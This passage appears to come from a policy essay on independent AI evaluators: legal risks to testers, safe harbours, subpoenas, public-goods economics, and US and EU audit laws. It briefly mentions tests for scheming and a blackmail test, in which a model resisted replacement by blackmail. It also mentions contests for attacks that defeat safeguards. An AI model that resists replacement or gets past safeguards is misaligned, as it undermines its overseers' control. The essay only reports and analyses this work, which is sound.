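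The most immediate penalty for outside evaluators is a ban. Around the end of 2023, Reid Southen, a film artist, tested whether the image generator Midjourney would reproduce frames from well-known films. It did, and Midjourney banned his account and then two more he opened. A ban can end a project halfway through, and it prevents the tester from checking whether the company has fixed the fault.

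Legal action is less likely but would cost far more. The main American computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids accessing a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court narrowed it in 2021, and the Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. But companies can also sue under the Act, and the department's policy doesn't bind them. It is also unclear whether testing a chatbot for racial bias or bad medical advice counts as security research.

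American copyright law adds another uncertainty because it forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption covering tests of AI models, but in October 2024 the office declined to recommend one. It reasoned that the obstacles they described came mostly from companies' terms and account bans, not from this part of copyright law. That reasoning slightly eases the worry about lawsuits, but companies can still ban researchers' accounts.

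Account bans are better documented than lawsuits against good-faith testers, but a company may describe a tester's methods very differently once it is in court. In February 2024, while defending itself against a copyright claim by the New York Times, OpenAI accused the newspaper of paying someone to hack its products, referring to prompts that got ChatGPT to reproduce articles. After reading that, a university lawyer might well advise a researcher to choose a safer project. As Adan and colleagues note, the fear of losing access can discourage unwelcome findings even without a threat. That fear affected some of METR's drafting.

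### What a safe harbour would protect

Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections for researchers who test in good faith and follow responsible rules for disclosing what they find, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, published in March 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue these researchers. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

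Account protection is harder to provide. A court can decide afterward whether a tester acted in good faith, but a developer's monitoring software has to react within minutes, and a researcher asking about nerve agents looks much like a criminal doing the same. If every user who claimed to be a researcher were exempt, anyone could bypass the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues suggested that trusted bodies such as universities could vet researchers in advance, and that people who lost their accounts should have a fair way to appeal. Appeals matter too because vetting would help an academic more than an independent tester like Southen.

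*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) extended the proposal by borrowing from the way software companies handle security bugs. Testers would report faults on a standard form, with enough detail for the developer to reproduce them. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of faults and protect the people who sent them. A shared system would also pass each report to other companies that might be affected, because an attack that works on one model often works on competing models.

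Developers have adopted parts of this. In August 2024 Anthropic expanded a scheme that paid invited testers up to $15,000 for attacks that reliably defeated its safeguards. OpenAI ran similar contests in 2025 for attacks on its biological safeguards. It chose participants from applicants and required them to sign non-disclosure agreements. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such schemes for others, published a model safe harbour for AI research that any developer can adopt.

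The contests pay for useful work, but they are a poor substitute for what Longpre and colleagues asked for, because the company picks the testers and the subject, and a non-disclosure agreement can keep a serious fault from the public. A developer's safe harbour also can't protect a tester from lawsuits by others. If an agent breaks into another organisation's website during a test, the developer can't waive that organisation's right to sue.

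### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits during its court fight with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Most of the seven were campaign groups rather than testers, but they included the Future of Life Institute, which grades OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index*.

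Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home during dinner with a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode had been campaigning for a state AI safety law, and Calvin accused OpenAI of using a lawsuit to intimidate its critics. The Midas Project, a small watchdog group, said OpenAI had asked it to list the journalists, congressional offices and former employees it had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

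Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side in the case. OpenAI wanted to know who was paying for the campaigns against it and whether Musk was coordinating them. Kwon called subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project both said Musk did not fund them.

Kwon's argument justifies questions about Musk's money and influence, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence about a state law, unless the company suspected Musk was behind that campaign too. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the affair did not seem great and acknowledged that saying so might risk his career.

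Small organisations had to spend time and get legal help to deal with the subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers had refused to cover it because of the subpoena. That could matter more than the legal bills, because a watchdog without liability insurance may not dare to publish. It is less clear that the subpoenas silenced anyone. Calvin and Johnston became more prominent critics afterwards, and the Future of Life Institute kept grading OpenAI. Any chilling effect would probably be greatest among groups that had not yet criticised the company.

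### Attacks on evaluators' methods and motives

Political critics can weaken an evaluator by persuading officials not to believe it, even if it keeps its access and funding. After the British institute criticised tests for scheming in July 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, said the institute had shown that such tests used a flawed method "effectively designed to grab headlines", Transformer reports. He was referring to experiments like the blackmail test that Anthropic, a developer, ran itself, but the same charge could discredit outside evaluators who use similar methods.

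Aengus Lynch, the lead researcher on the blackmail test, agreed that his team had set out to produce a shocking demonstration. He thought it was important to show people what the risks look like, and said the model could always have accepted being replaced. Evan Hubinger, a colleague at Anthropic, said they had made clear that the test did not represent normal use. The British institute wanted more rigorous research because it took the danger seriously. Sacks was right that some tests were weak and that many headlines exaggerated them, but the institute's criticism doesn't support dismissing the whole field.

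Attacks on evaluators' motives became more common after Anthropic proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) objected to METR's links with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. It also noted that Paul Christiano, whose research group METR grew out of, had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Readers can reasonably want to know about such friendships, but The Blaze named no finding that METR had got wrong, and its complaint about METR's "globalist roots" doesn't help readers find one.

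Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, has put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, and Forbes valued them at $500 million in November 2025. Kevin Bass, who writes on Substack, claims that this wealth helps to fund METR through two philanthropic organisations, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, and he wants Congress to investigate. His post had nearly five million views when Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* described it without verifying the claim. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. Moskovitz said that his foundation held them and that he got no personal benefit.

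These replies don't rule out an indirect link, and METR could help by publishing how much each large donor gives. Bass would still need to show that the money had affected METR's conclusions.

METR has not visibly lost any access because of the attacks. Anthropic gave it the deepest access of any evaluator a month after The Blaze's article, and OpenAI signed its agreement a month after that. The clearest political casualty was Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the White House removed from the American government's testing centre. Private evaluators may fear similar treatment if they come to depend on government contracts or licences.

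Kalkar and colleagues suggest a way to make accusations of political bias less plausible. Lawmakers would decide which risks justify regulation, and evaluators would only test for those risks and report what they found. But an evaluator that discovered a danger lawmakers hadn't listed would still need the freedom to report it.

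## How much of a lost safety effort can private actors replace?

Published safety testing is what economists call a public good. Once someone pays to find out that an AI model is dangerous and publishes the result, people who paid nothing benefit as much as those who paid. Each possible funder therefore has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard economic model of this problem to study how far government spending "crowds out" private giving. The model can also be used to estimate how much private money appears when a government stops paying.

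In the model, each giver sees what the others give and chooses the amount that suits it best. Giving settles when no giver wants to change its own gift.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a charitable funder has 10 units of money to divide between AI testing and other spending. It wants some of both, so it maximises its other spending multiplied by total testing, including testing that others pay for.

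If the government supplies 6 units of testing and the funder gives *g*, the funder maximises (10 − *g*) × (6 + *g*). The product is largest when the two brackets are equal, so the funder gives 2 and total testing is 8. If the government stops paying, the funder maximises (10 − *g*) × *g* and gives 5, so total testing falls to 5. The funder has added 3 units, replacing half of the 6 that the government withdrew. It stops there because it values the other things it would give up for another unit more than the extra testing.

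Adding a second, identical funder raises the replaced share to two thirds. After the cut, each funder gives about 3.3 units, less than it would alone, because it also benefits from the other's gift. Both would be better off if they agreed to give 5 units each, but each would then be tempted to give less. Ley (1996), in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods*, uses diagrams to show why uncoordinated giving generally leaves everyone worse off than an agreement could.

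| Invented case | Government supplies | Private funders give | Total testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One funder, before the cut | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| One funder, after the cut | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Two funders, before the cut | 6 | 2.7 | 8.7 |
| Two funders, after the cut | 0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| One funder, after the cut, which also gets the 6 units back in lower taxes | 0 | 8 | 8 |

The last row shows that the funder replaces the whole loss if the government had been taxing the funder to pay for the testing and now returns the money. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) says this was one of the results that startled economists in 1986. The MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Public Goods* work through the case of a single giver and find that replacement is generally only partial if other people were paying some of the tax. AI testing is much closer to this second case, since millions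 of taxpayers fund the American and British testing bodies and very few of them would give their tax savings to METR.

Real donors probably respond less than the model predicts. Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that if people cared only about the total, the share of people who give would shrink towards zero as the economy grew, which is not how charity works. He later argued that many people also enjoy giving, and found that in that case government money displaces only part of private giving. So a donor who gives mainly for the satisfaction may hardly react when the government stops giving. Research on real charities has often found that public grants have little or no detectable effect on donations.

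The large donors who fund AI evaluators follow the field closely and may react more to cutbacks. But METR's fundraising in 2026 is poor evidence of this, because most of the fundraising period came before the American centre stopped publishing its assessments.

### When the developer limits access

Money can buy only as much testing as the developer permits. To add this limit to the example, let total testing equal the lesser of what the money would buy and what the developer allows. If the developer allows 3 units, the single funder gives 3 after the government's cut instead of 5, because the other 2 would buy nothing. It would still give 3 if its budget doubled to 20. If the developer withdraws all access, testing falls to zero regardless of funding.

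Private actors can replace much of the lost bias testing on released chatbots, where the main limit is money, but little of the lost testing on unreleased models, where the limit is usually the developer's permission.

### Salamon's four failures

Lester Salamon, who studied nonprofits, argued in *Of Market Failure, Voluntary Failure, and Third-Party Government* (1987) that voluntary groups often respond to a new problem first, because they are easier to organise than a government programme, and that governments step in where the volunteers fall short. Economists had tended to see charities as filling gaps left by markets and governments. The history of AI testing fits Salamon's account quite well, since METR's team began work before either government had an institute.

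He identified four ways in which voluntary provision falls short. The first, philanthropic insufficiency, is that donors give too little money, largely because of the free-riding in the model above. This is not the most obvious problem in AI at the moment, at least for METR, which has recently received more in donations than several years of the American centre's budget.

Philanthropic particularism means that donors favour some causes and groups over others. Even donors with broad sympathies may do this because, according to the MIT notes, someone whose gift is small compared with total spending does best by giving all of it to the cause where it seems most valuable. If most AI donors fear catastrophe more than discrimination, a cut in bias testing could therefore attract almost no replacement funding, even if every donor cares about bias. Philanthropic paternalism, a closely related concept,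 means that the people with the money decide what society needs. Voters can remove a government that tests for the wrong things, but they can't remove METR's donors.

The fourth, philanthropic amateurism, is a lack of professional skill. It fits AI testing least well, because evaluators recruit from the same small pool of specialists as developers do.

Governments can correct for these failures by raising taxes, setting priorities through elections and enforcing standards, so Salamon favoured partnership, which was already common. *Government Nonprofit Cooperation* (Salamon and Toepler, 2015) reports that by the late 1980s American nonprofits received about four times as much support from government as from private charity. The size of the nonprofit sector is therefore a poor guide to what donors could do on their own. Unusually, AI evaluation has grown with very little public money.

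### The list of software flaws

Two American cases from 2025 offer a rough test of these theories. The first involves Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a list that gives each publicly known software flaw its own number so that security teams know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, a nonprofit, runs the list under contract to CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

On Tuesday 15 April, MITRE confirmed that the funding would lapse the next day. The industry was alarmed, and late that night CISA extended the contract, according to Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025) reports that the agency used an option in its $57.8 million agreement with MITRE that kept the list running for another 11 months.

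Outsiders had moved almost as fast. On the Wednesday, long-standing participants in the programme announced a nonprofit, the CVE Foundation, to protect the list's future and independence, according to Government Technology. Luxembourg's computer incident centre launched a decentralised numbering system, The Stack reports, and the security firm VulnCheck reserved blocks of CVE numbers in case the supply was interrupted. None of them had to take over, because the government kept paying. The outcry may well have helped, but CISA might have renewed the contract anyway.

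The longer-term rescue also came from the government. CISA and MITRE negotiated a new contract, and CSO (2026) reports that the list seems to have become a protected item in the agency's budget, so it no longer competes for leftover funds. The CVE Foundation then began to reconsider its purpose. A commentator on Energy Central, a site for the power industry, claims without giving a source that the foundation had found more than enough money to run the list and that CISA fought to keep control. If he is right, the foundation still lacked the access it needed after finding the money.

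Casey Ellis, who founded the security company Bugcrowd, told Lyons of The Register that the scare had already reduced confidence in the list, and that the rush of alternatives could split the standard. The European Union has since launched its own system, although its cybersecurity agency says it remains committed to CVE. A common numbering system gets worse if several helpful organisations each start their own, unlike in the public-goods model, where an extra contributor never hurts. The list gained stable funding but not much openness, because the new contract is secret and MITRE has refused to show it even to a member of the CVE board.

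CISA was still in charge of the CVE list in September 2026, when it published a framework for improving the quality of the list's data (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*).

### The disaster database

In the second case, a private organisation did take over. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the government's weather and oceans agency, kept a database of American weather disasters since 1980 that each caused at least $1 billion in damage. On 8 May 2025, NOAA announced in *Billion Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2025) that it would keep the archive but add no disasters from after 2024.

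Freedman (2025), in *NOAA ends extreme weather database that has tracked cost of disasters*, wrote that a nonprofit or company could not easily replicate the database because it relied on private data that industry had shared with the government. A climate-risk modeller who worked closely with the database told him that extending the analysis would be "nearly impossible" without a lot of money or access to commercial models.

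Climate Central, a nonprofit that communicates climate science, brought the database back five and a half months later. It had hired Adam Smith, the database's lead scientist at NOAA for 15 years. Smith said he had left the agency voluntarily after facing pressure to stop the work, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Carrier Management (2025). Climate Central (2025) announced that the new version contained the full archive, used the same peer-reviewed methods and included figures for the first half of 2025. Smith told Glasser (2025), in *Billion-dollar disaster data returns*, that Climate Central had replicated all of the original data sources and partnerships. He also planned to add disasters costing as little as $100 million and to count wildfires individually, which would make the private version more detailed than the government's.

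Most of the database survived, but users lost several months of updates. The Bond Buyer reports that NOAA never counted a $1.6 billion disaster in St Louis. It also cites a warning from the rating agency AM Best about catastrophe bonds, which let insurers pass disaster risk to investors. Some of these bonds used NOAA's figures. Marketplace (2025) reported that Liz Henderson of the insurance broker Aon had called the database "a single source of truth" and feared that insurers would turn to private sources and form different views of the same risk. Climate Central probably prevented most of this divergence by reviving the database quickly.

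The private version still depends on the government. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* (2026) lists the National Weather Service, the Department of Agriculture and the federal disaster agency, FEMA, among its sources. The weather service had lost many staff by the time the government database closed. If these agencies stopped collecting the figures, Climate Central could not collect them all itself.

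A database also costs little compared with most of what governments do. When FEMA's future became uncertain, an association of towns along the Mississippi arranged for a charity to deliver aid within 72 hours of a disaster. The association's director, Colin Wellenkamp, told Wisconsin Watch (2025) that such schemes were "not meant to replace federal capacity", and that few states could afford to recover from a billion-dollar disaster alone.

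### Why an AI test is harder to revive

Climate Central was able to hire the expert, follow published methods and get the data. Freedman's sources had doubted that the data would be available, and it probably was because the people who held it had no reason to want the project to end. Insurers used the results, and their trade association had praised the database for making the public aware of extreme weather.

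An outsider who revives a safety test that a developer has dropped may find something that delays the developer's product. A safety researcher who leaves the company can take her skills to a nonprofit, as Smith did, but she loses access to its unreleased models. A government tester who leaves similarly loses access to classified information.

In AI, the closest equivalents to the disaster database are probably public benchmarks that anyone can run on released models, and scorecards based on published documents. If their current owners stopped maintaining them, a modest grant and one or two of the original staff might be enough to keep them going. Tests that need a developer's private records look more like the CVE list, whose future depended on the organisation that controlled it.

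### Does outside testing excuse cuts?

Outside testing might also cause some of the cuts it is meant to offset. If a government in the example had the same preferences as the funder, it would withdraw half a unit of testing for every unit outsiders added. In laboratory games, players have contributed less to a shared project when they knew a compulsory tax would pay for it if they fell short. A developer in a hurry might likewise trim its own tests because METR will look at the model anyway, and mention METR to worried customers.

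The danger seems greater with governments. A developer needs its own tests to find and fix faults, even if it invites many outside testers, but a finance ministry can argue that the state doesn't need testers when a whole sector of nonprofits already does the work. Scale AI came close to making this argument when it presented its agreement with the American institute as a saving for governments.

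The known cuts offer little support for this view. The reported reasons for the main ones were competition between developers and, at the American centre, a struggle inside the administration. Outside testing was not among them, though a company that was relying on METR to do its work would be unlikely to say so. NOAA stopped maintaining the disaster database before Climate Central took over, so private provision can't have caused that cut. But Climate Central may have made it easier for the government to stay out. Congress was discussing the subject while the nonprofit was rebuilding the database, and its spokesman declined to comment on any legislation, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Welch.

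The opposite view is that outsiders make it harder to withdraw quietly, as the graders do by recording dropped pledges. The CVE scare is the best example of exposure changing a decision, or at least shortly preceding a change, since the government found the money within a day of MITRE's warning. Security teams use the list constantly and would have quickly noticed its absence. Hardly anyone uses AI safety test results in their daily work, so a developer can drop a test without inconveniencing anybody until something goes wrong. This may be why publicity has achieved less in AI, where short testing schedules continued after newspapers reported them and Anthropic has not restored its promise to pause.

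Many evaluators see their work as an addition to other kinds of oversight. The September 2026 letter from the AI Evaluator Forum describes embedded evaluation as "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" wider efforts, including greater public transparency and more access for independent researchers. People from METR, Transluce, SecureBio and SaferAI signed it in a personal capacity. They would all benefit from greater outside access, but their point is also practical, because much of what Transluce and METR examine is the developers' own tests and risk reports. If developers did less testing, the evaluators would have less to check, much as Climate Central would have less data if federal agencies stopped counting damaged homes.

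The Future of Life Institute's comparison of developers gives this view some support, because the companies that invited the most outside testers also tended to do a fair amount of testing themselves. But caution might lead a company to do both, so the pattern doesn't show whether one affects the other. A better test would compare the staff hours a developer spent on a subject, such as biological weapons, before and after an outside evaluator took it up. Developers don't publish those figures, but METR's staff at Anthropic could ask for them.

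## Could law make outside testing last?

Unlike donors, a law could give outside evaluators the right to see a developer's private records and penalize developers that refuse. At the start of December 2026, no American law in force did either. Illinois will require audits from 2028 and a stronger bill is before Congress, but most existing American rules only require developers to report what outside testing they had.

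### Disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report on its risks that includes how far outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) finds the California, New York and Illinois laws very similar, apart from the audit provision in the Illinois law.

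SB 53 requires large developers to say whether outsiders tested their models, though a developer could apparently comply by reporting that none had. Even that would be an improvement on what Meta disclosed about Llama 4. The Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside testing for that model, so readers had to guess whether there had been any.

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified outside evaluators test their most advanced models for large-scale risks, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside tests if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the full process, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find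 one. Signatories also agree to give some outside evaluators free access to the models after release and not to sue them over good-faith tests.

The exception for developers that can't find a qualified outside evaluator could be large, because few exist and they may turn down a developer that offers poor terms. Signing the EU's code of practice is also voluntary, and Meta refused. The AI Act still applies to Meta, but it lets developers do the required evaluations themselves.

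### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. It is the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI With New* (2026). It uses California's thresholds for computing power and revenue. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year.

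The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, and only the state's attorney general can bring the case. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, so bad publicity would probably deter it more than the fine would.

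The auditor checks whether the developer followed its own published framework and the act's other rules on safety and reporting, but doesn't have to test a model. It could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without finding out whether the tests were any good. The developer also writes the framework, so it can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. Under this law, if Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause, it would only have had to publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

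The audit would be much better at catching a cut that a developer hadn't announced. In 2025, the Financial Times had to rely on anonymous sources to report that OpenAI had run its promised fine-tuning tests in full only on older models. If a framework contained a promise like that, an auditor could look for the test records and report any that were missing.

The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of published documents, but doesn't mention staff interviews or use of the model. The developer may make the auditor read documents on the developer's premises and forbid it to take notes. Even state officials who ask for the audit report are entitled only to a redacted copy.

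The act also protects safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, but it doesn't list auditors. An employee who told an auditor about a skipped test would therefore have less protection than one who told the attorney general, which seems a bad arrangement after the dismissals at OpenAI.

Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers release a model about every two months. At that rate, about six could come out between one Illinois audit and the next, and the audit can't delay any of them.

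### Approving the testers

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates an official status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the risks of AI systems. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria for this status by 1 January 2028, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also set out how an organisation could lose the status. The law does not require developers to hire an IVO.

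CIO Dive reports that a companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. Kalkar and colleagues give 2029 as the deadline for auditors to register. These laws could eventually help an Illinois developer find a competent auditor, but California's criteria aren't due until the day the Illinois audits begin.

Other states are experimenting on a smaller scale. In May 2026, Connecticut passed a law setting up a pilot programme with up to five IVOs, which will check AI systems against state standards. Virginia is studying whether IVOs would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would offer a voluntary licence and let each IVO choose which risks it assesses.

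### How a licensed organisation would work

The most ambitious American proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as waiting in committee.

The bill has two size thresholds, both measured over three years. A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It would need an annual audit much like the Illinois one, except that the auditor could also question staff and examine computer systems. A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. It would need the audit and continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, which would work like this:

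1. An organisation applies for a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits its methods and its staff's qualifications, and has to show that it is independent of the AI industry.
2. The developer hires a licensed IVO "of its choice", as the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, puts it.
3. The developer gives the IVO unredacted records and access to staff and systems. It can impose security rules, but the IVO must report any important limits on what it could see.
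4. The IVO judges whether the developer's safeguards are adequate, including for models that only its own staff use.
5. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time.
6. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
7. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

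If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only after a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

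Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from its autumn 2026 study. Under the bill, Anthropic could still redact the public version, but the government could read the full report and review whether the redactions were too broad. The fines would also matter more than in Illinois because each day of a continuing violation counts separately, at up to $1 million. A developer that went 100 days without a required IVO could owe up to $100 million.

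The fourth step is the hardest. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator can measure whether a model helps with a cyberattack, but has no way to weigh that risk against the benefit of faster medical research. Kalkar and colleagues would have IVOs only check a system against requirements that others have set, and leave regulators or courts to decide what follows.

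They also propose some rules that the bill lacks. The IVO would record its plan before testing began, so that readers could tell planned tests from later exploration. An independent arbitrator would settle disputes over access. The IVO could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer couldn't pass by withholding records. Even with legal powers, an auditor may not get the records it needs. Michigan's auditor general asked the state's unemployment agency for data about its automated system, but the agency, which depended on an outside software company, failed to provide complete, credible data in time.

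### Who would run the federal system?

The assessments wouldn't start until a year after the under secretary licensed the first IVO with room for a client. A slow or hostile department could therefore delay the scheme by licensing nobody. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticises the bill for including so little about the office that would run the scheme. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary, so the office could face the kind of political pressure that has disrupted the American testing centre.

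The bill would also stop states from imposing their own new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk reporting, outside audits and verification. Its sponsors' summary cites the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of the kind of law they mean. If the bill passed early in 2027, the first federal audits would be due around the time the Illinois ones are meant to start. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but a later Congress or administration could weaken outside testing in every state at once.

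A separate bill would establish the testing centre in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress provided for 2026 but only about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte, who also sponsored this bill, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

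Legal status would make the centre harder to abolish. It wouldn't by itself bring back the public reports, which stopped while the centre stayed open. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a similar plan in a wider federal draft from June. Under that plan, the commerce secretary would appoint the centre's director, so a secretary who disliked the centre's findings would still have plenty of influence over it.

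### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee on the subject, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, the Associated Press reported.

A company that breaks the accord faces no legal penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues think this kind of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators, could reduce the value of independent verification.

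The companies can act on the accord now, which is an advantage over the Illinois law. OpenAI linked its November agreements with outside evaluators to the accord, but it could end those agreements without breaking any law.

| Rule | Status | What it requires from outsiders | Who picks them | Maximum penalty for a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025; signing is voluntary | Evaluation, with two exceptions | Developer | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
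| California SB 53 | In force | Nothing; developers disclose any outside testing | Developer, if it wants one | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Nothing; mainly disclosure by developers | Developer, if it wants one | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from January 2028 | Annual audit of compliance | Developer | $1 million, then $3 million |
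| California SB 813 | Criteria due by January 2028 | Nothing; IVOs are optional | Developer, if it wants one | None for going without an IVO |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | Annual audit; for the largest, assessment at least every six months | Developer, from licensed IVOs for the assessment | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order |
| White House Accord | Signed September 2026 | An external auditor | Unclear | None |

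### Should developers choose their auditors?

Every rule in the table that requires an outsider, except perhaps the accord, lets the developer choose who that is. The bans on tying pay to the audit's result don't stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of being hired again.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act can reply that an IVO could lose its licence. The under secretary would have to revoke it if a model the IVO had approved turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The under secretary could also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings. That is a stronger deterrent than anything in the Illinois law. But if only three or four organisations had licences, a regulator might hesitate to revoke one.

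The common fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose would take the choice of tester away from developers. The Gujarat trial partly supports this, since random assignment was one of the reforms that made auditors there more honest. The main obstacle is probably getting developers or Congress to agree.

Kalkar and colleagues would also forbid IVOs to sell advice to the companies they evaluate, much as American law restricts what financial auditors can sell to their clients. Illinois bars an auditor with a "financial interest" in the developer but doesn't define the term, so it is unclear whether the rule would exclude Accenture, which helps other companies use Anthropic's models.

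### What would auditors check against?

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist for AI safety. The AEF-1 standard covers the conditions for an evaluation rather than how to judge a developer's safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues point out that nobody yet accredits AI evaluators, and that there is no established way to show that many of their tests measure what they are supposed to. An official audit could therefore give a weak test more credibility than it deserves.

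They don't think governments should wait for the science to mature. A regulator could at first license an IVO based only on what can be checked now, such as the IVO's expertise, security and record-keeping, and add approved test methods to the licence as researchers validate them. Each licence would apply to one kind of work, so an IVO that specialises in classroom software couldn't certify a model's hacking ability. Regulators could also test IVOs by slipping practice cases into their normal work, as some forensic laboratories do.

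This seems right for access, time and reporting, where bad practice is already easy to recognise. The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary 180 days to write minimum requirements. That is enough time to cover those basics, but not to settle how to test whether a model is deceiving its developer.

The rules also differ in which harms they cover. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act both define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Auditors using that definition would have little reason to check whether a chatbot treats job applicants differently by race. Kalkar and colleagues object to this narrow focus and would base the need for an independent check on factors such as how severe and reversible the harm could be. They suggest that a tool for screening job applicants might qualify. Connecticut's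 trial might cover some of those harms, depending on the standards the state sets.

### How much legal protection should a pass buy?

Some plans reward verified developers by making them harder to sue. An earlier draft of SB 813 would have given certified developers a legal presumption in their favour, according to LegiPlex's summary, *California Senate Bill SB813*. But companies could buy the cheapest certificate that courts accept, and an injured person would then have to overcome the presumption that came with it.

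California largely dropped the idea. Under the final text, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. That seems a sensible compromise, because a careful developer gets some credit and its opponent can still argue that the audit was poor. Connecticut will offer verified companies "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which could help them more or less than California's rule would, depending on how judges treat it.

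The FRONTIER Act protects the IVO instead of the developer. If a model assessed by an IVO caused a catastrophe, a victim could sue the IVO only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. An IVO that had followed the rules could not be found to have committed such misconduct.

There is a decent case for some protection. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster, and the fear of a lawsuit could keep careful evaluators out of the market. But this version would also protect an IVO that was merely careless, leaving the loss of its licence as the main penalty for poor work. A cap on damages could keep small evaluators in business without excusing negligence entirely.

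### Costs and small companies

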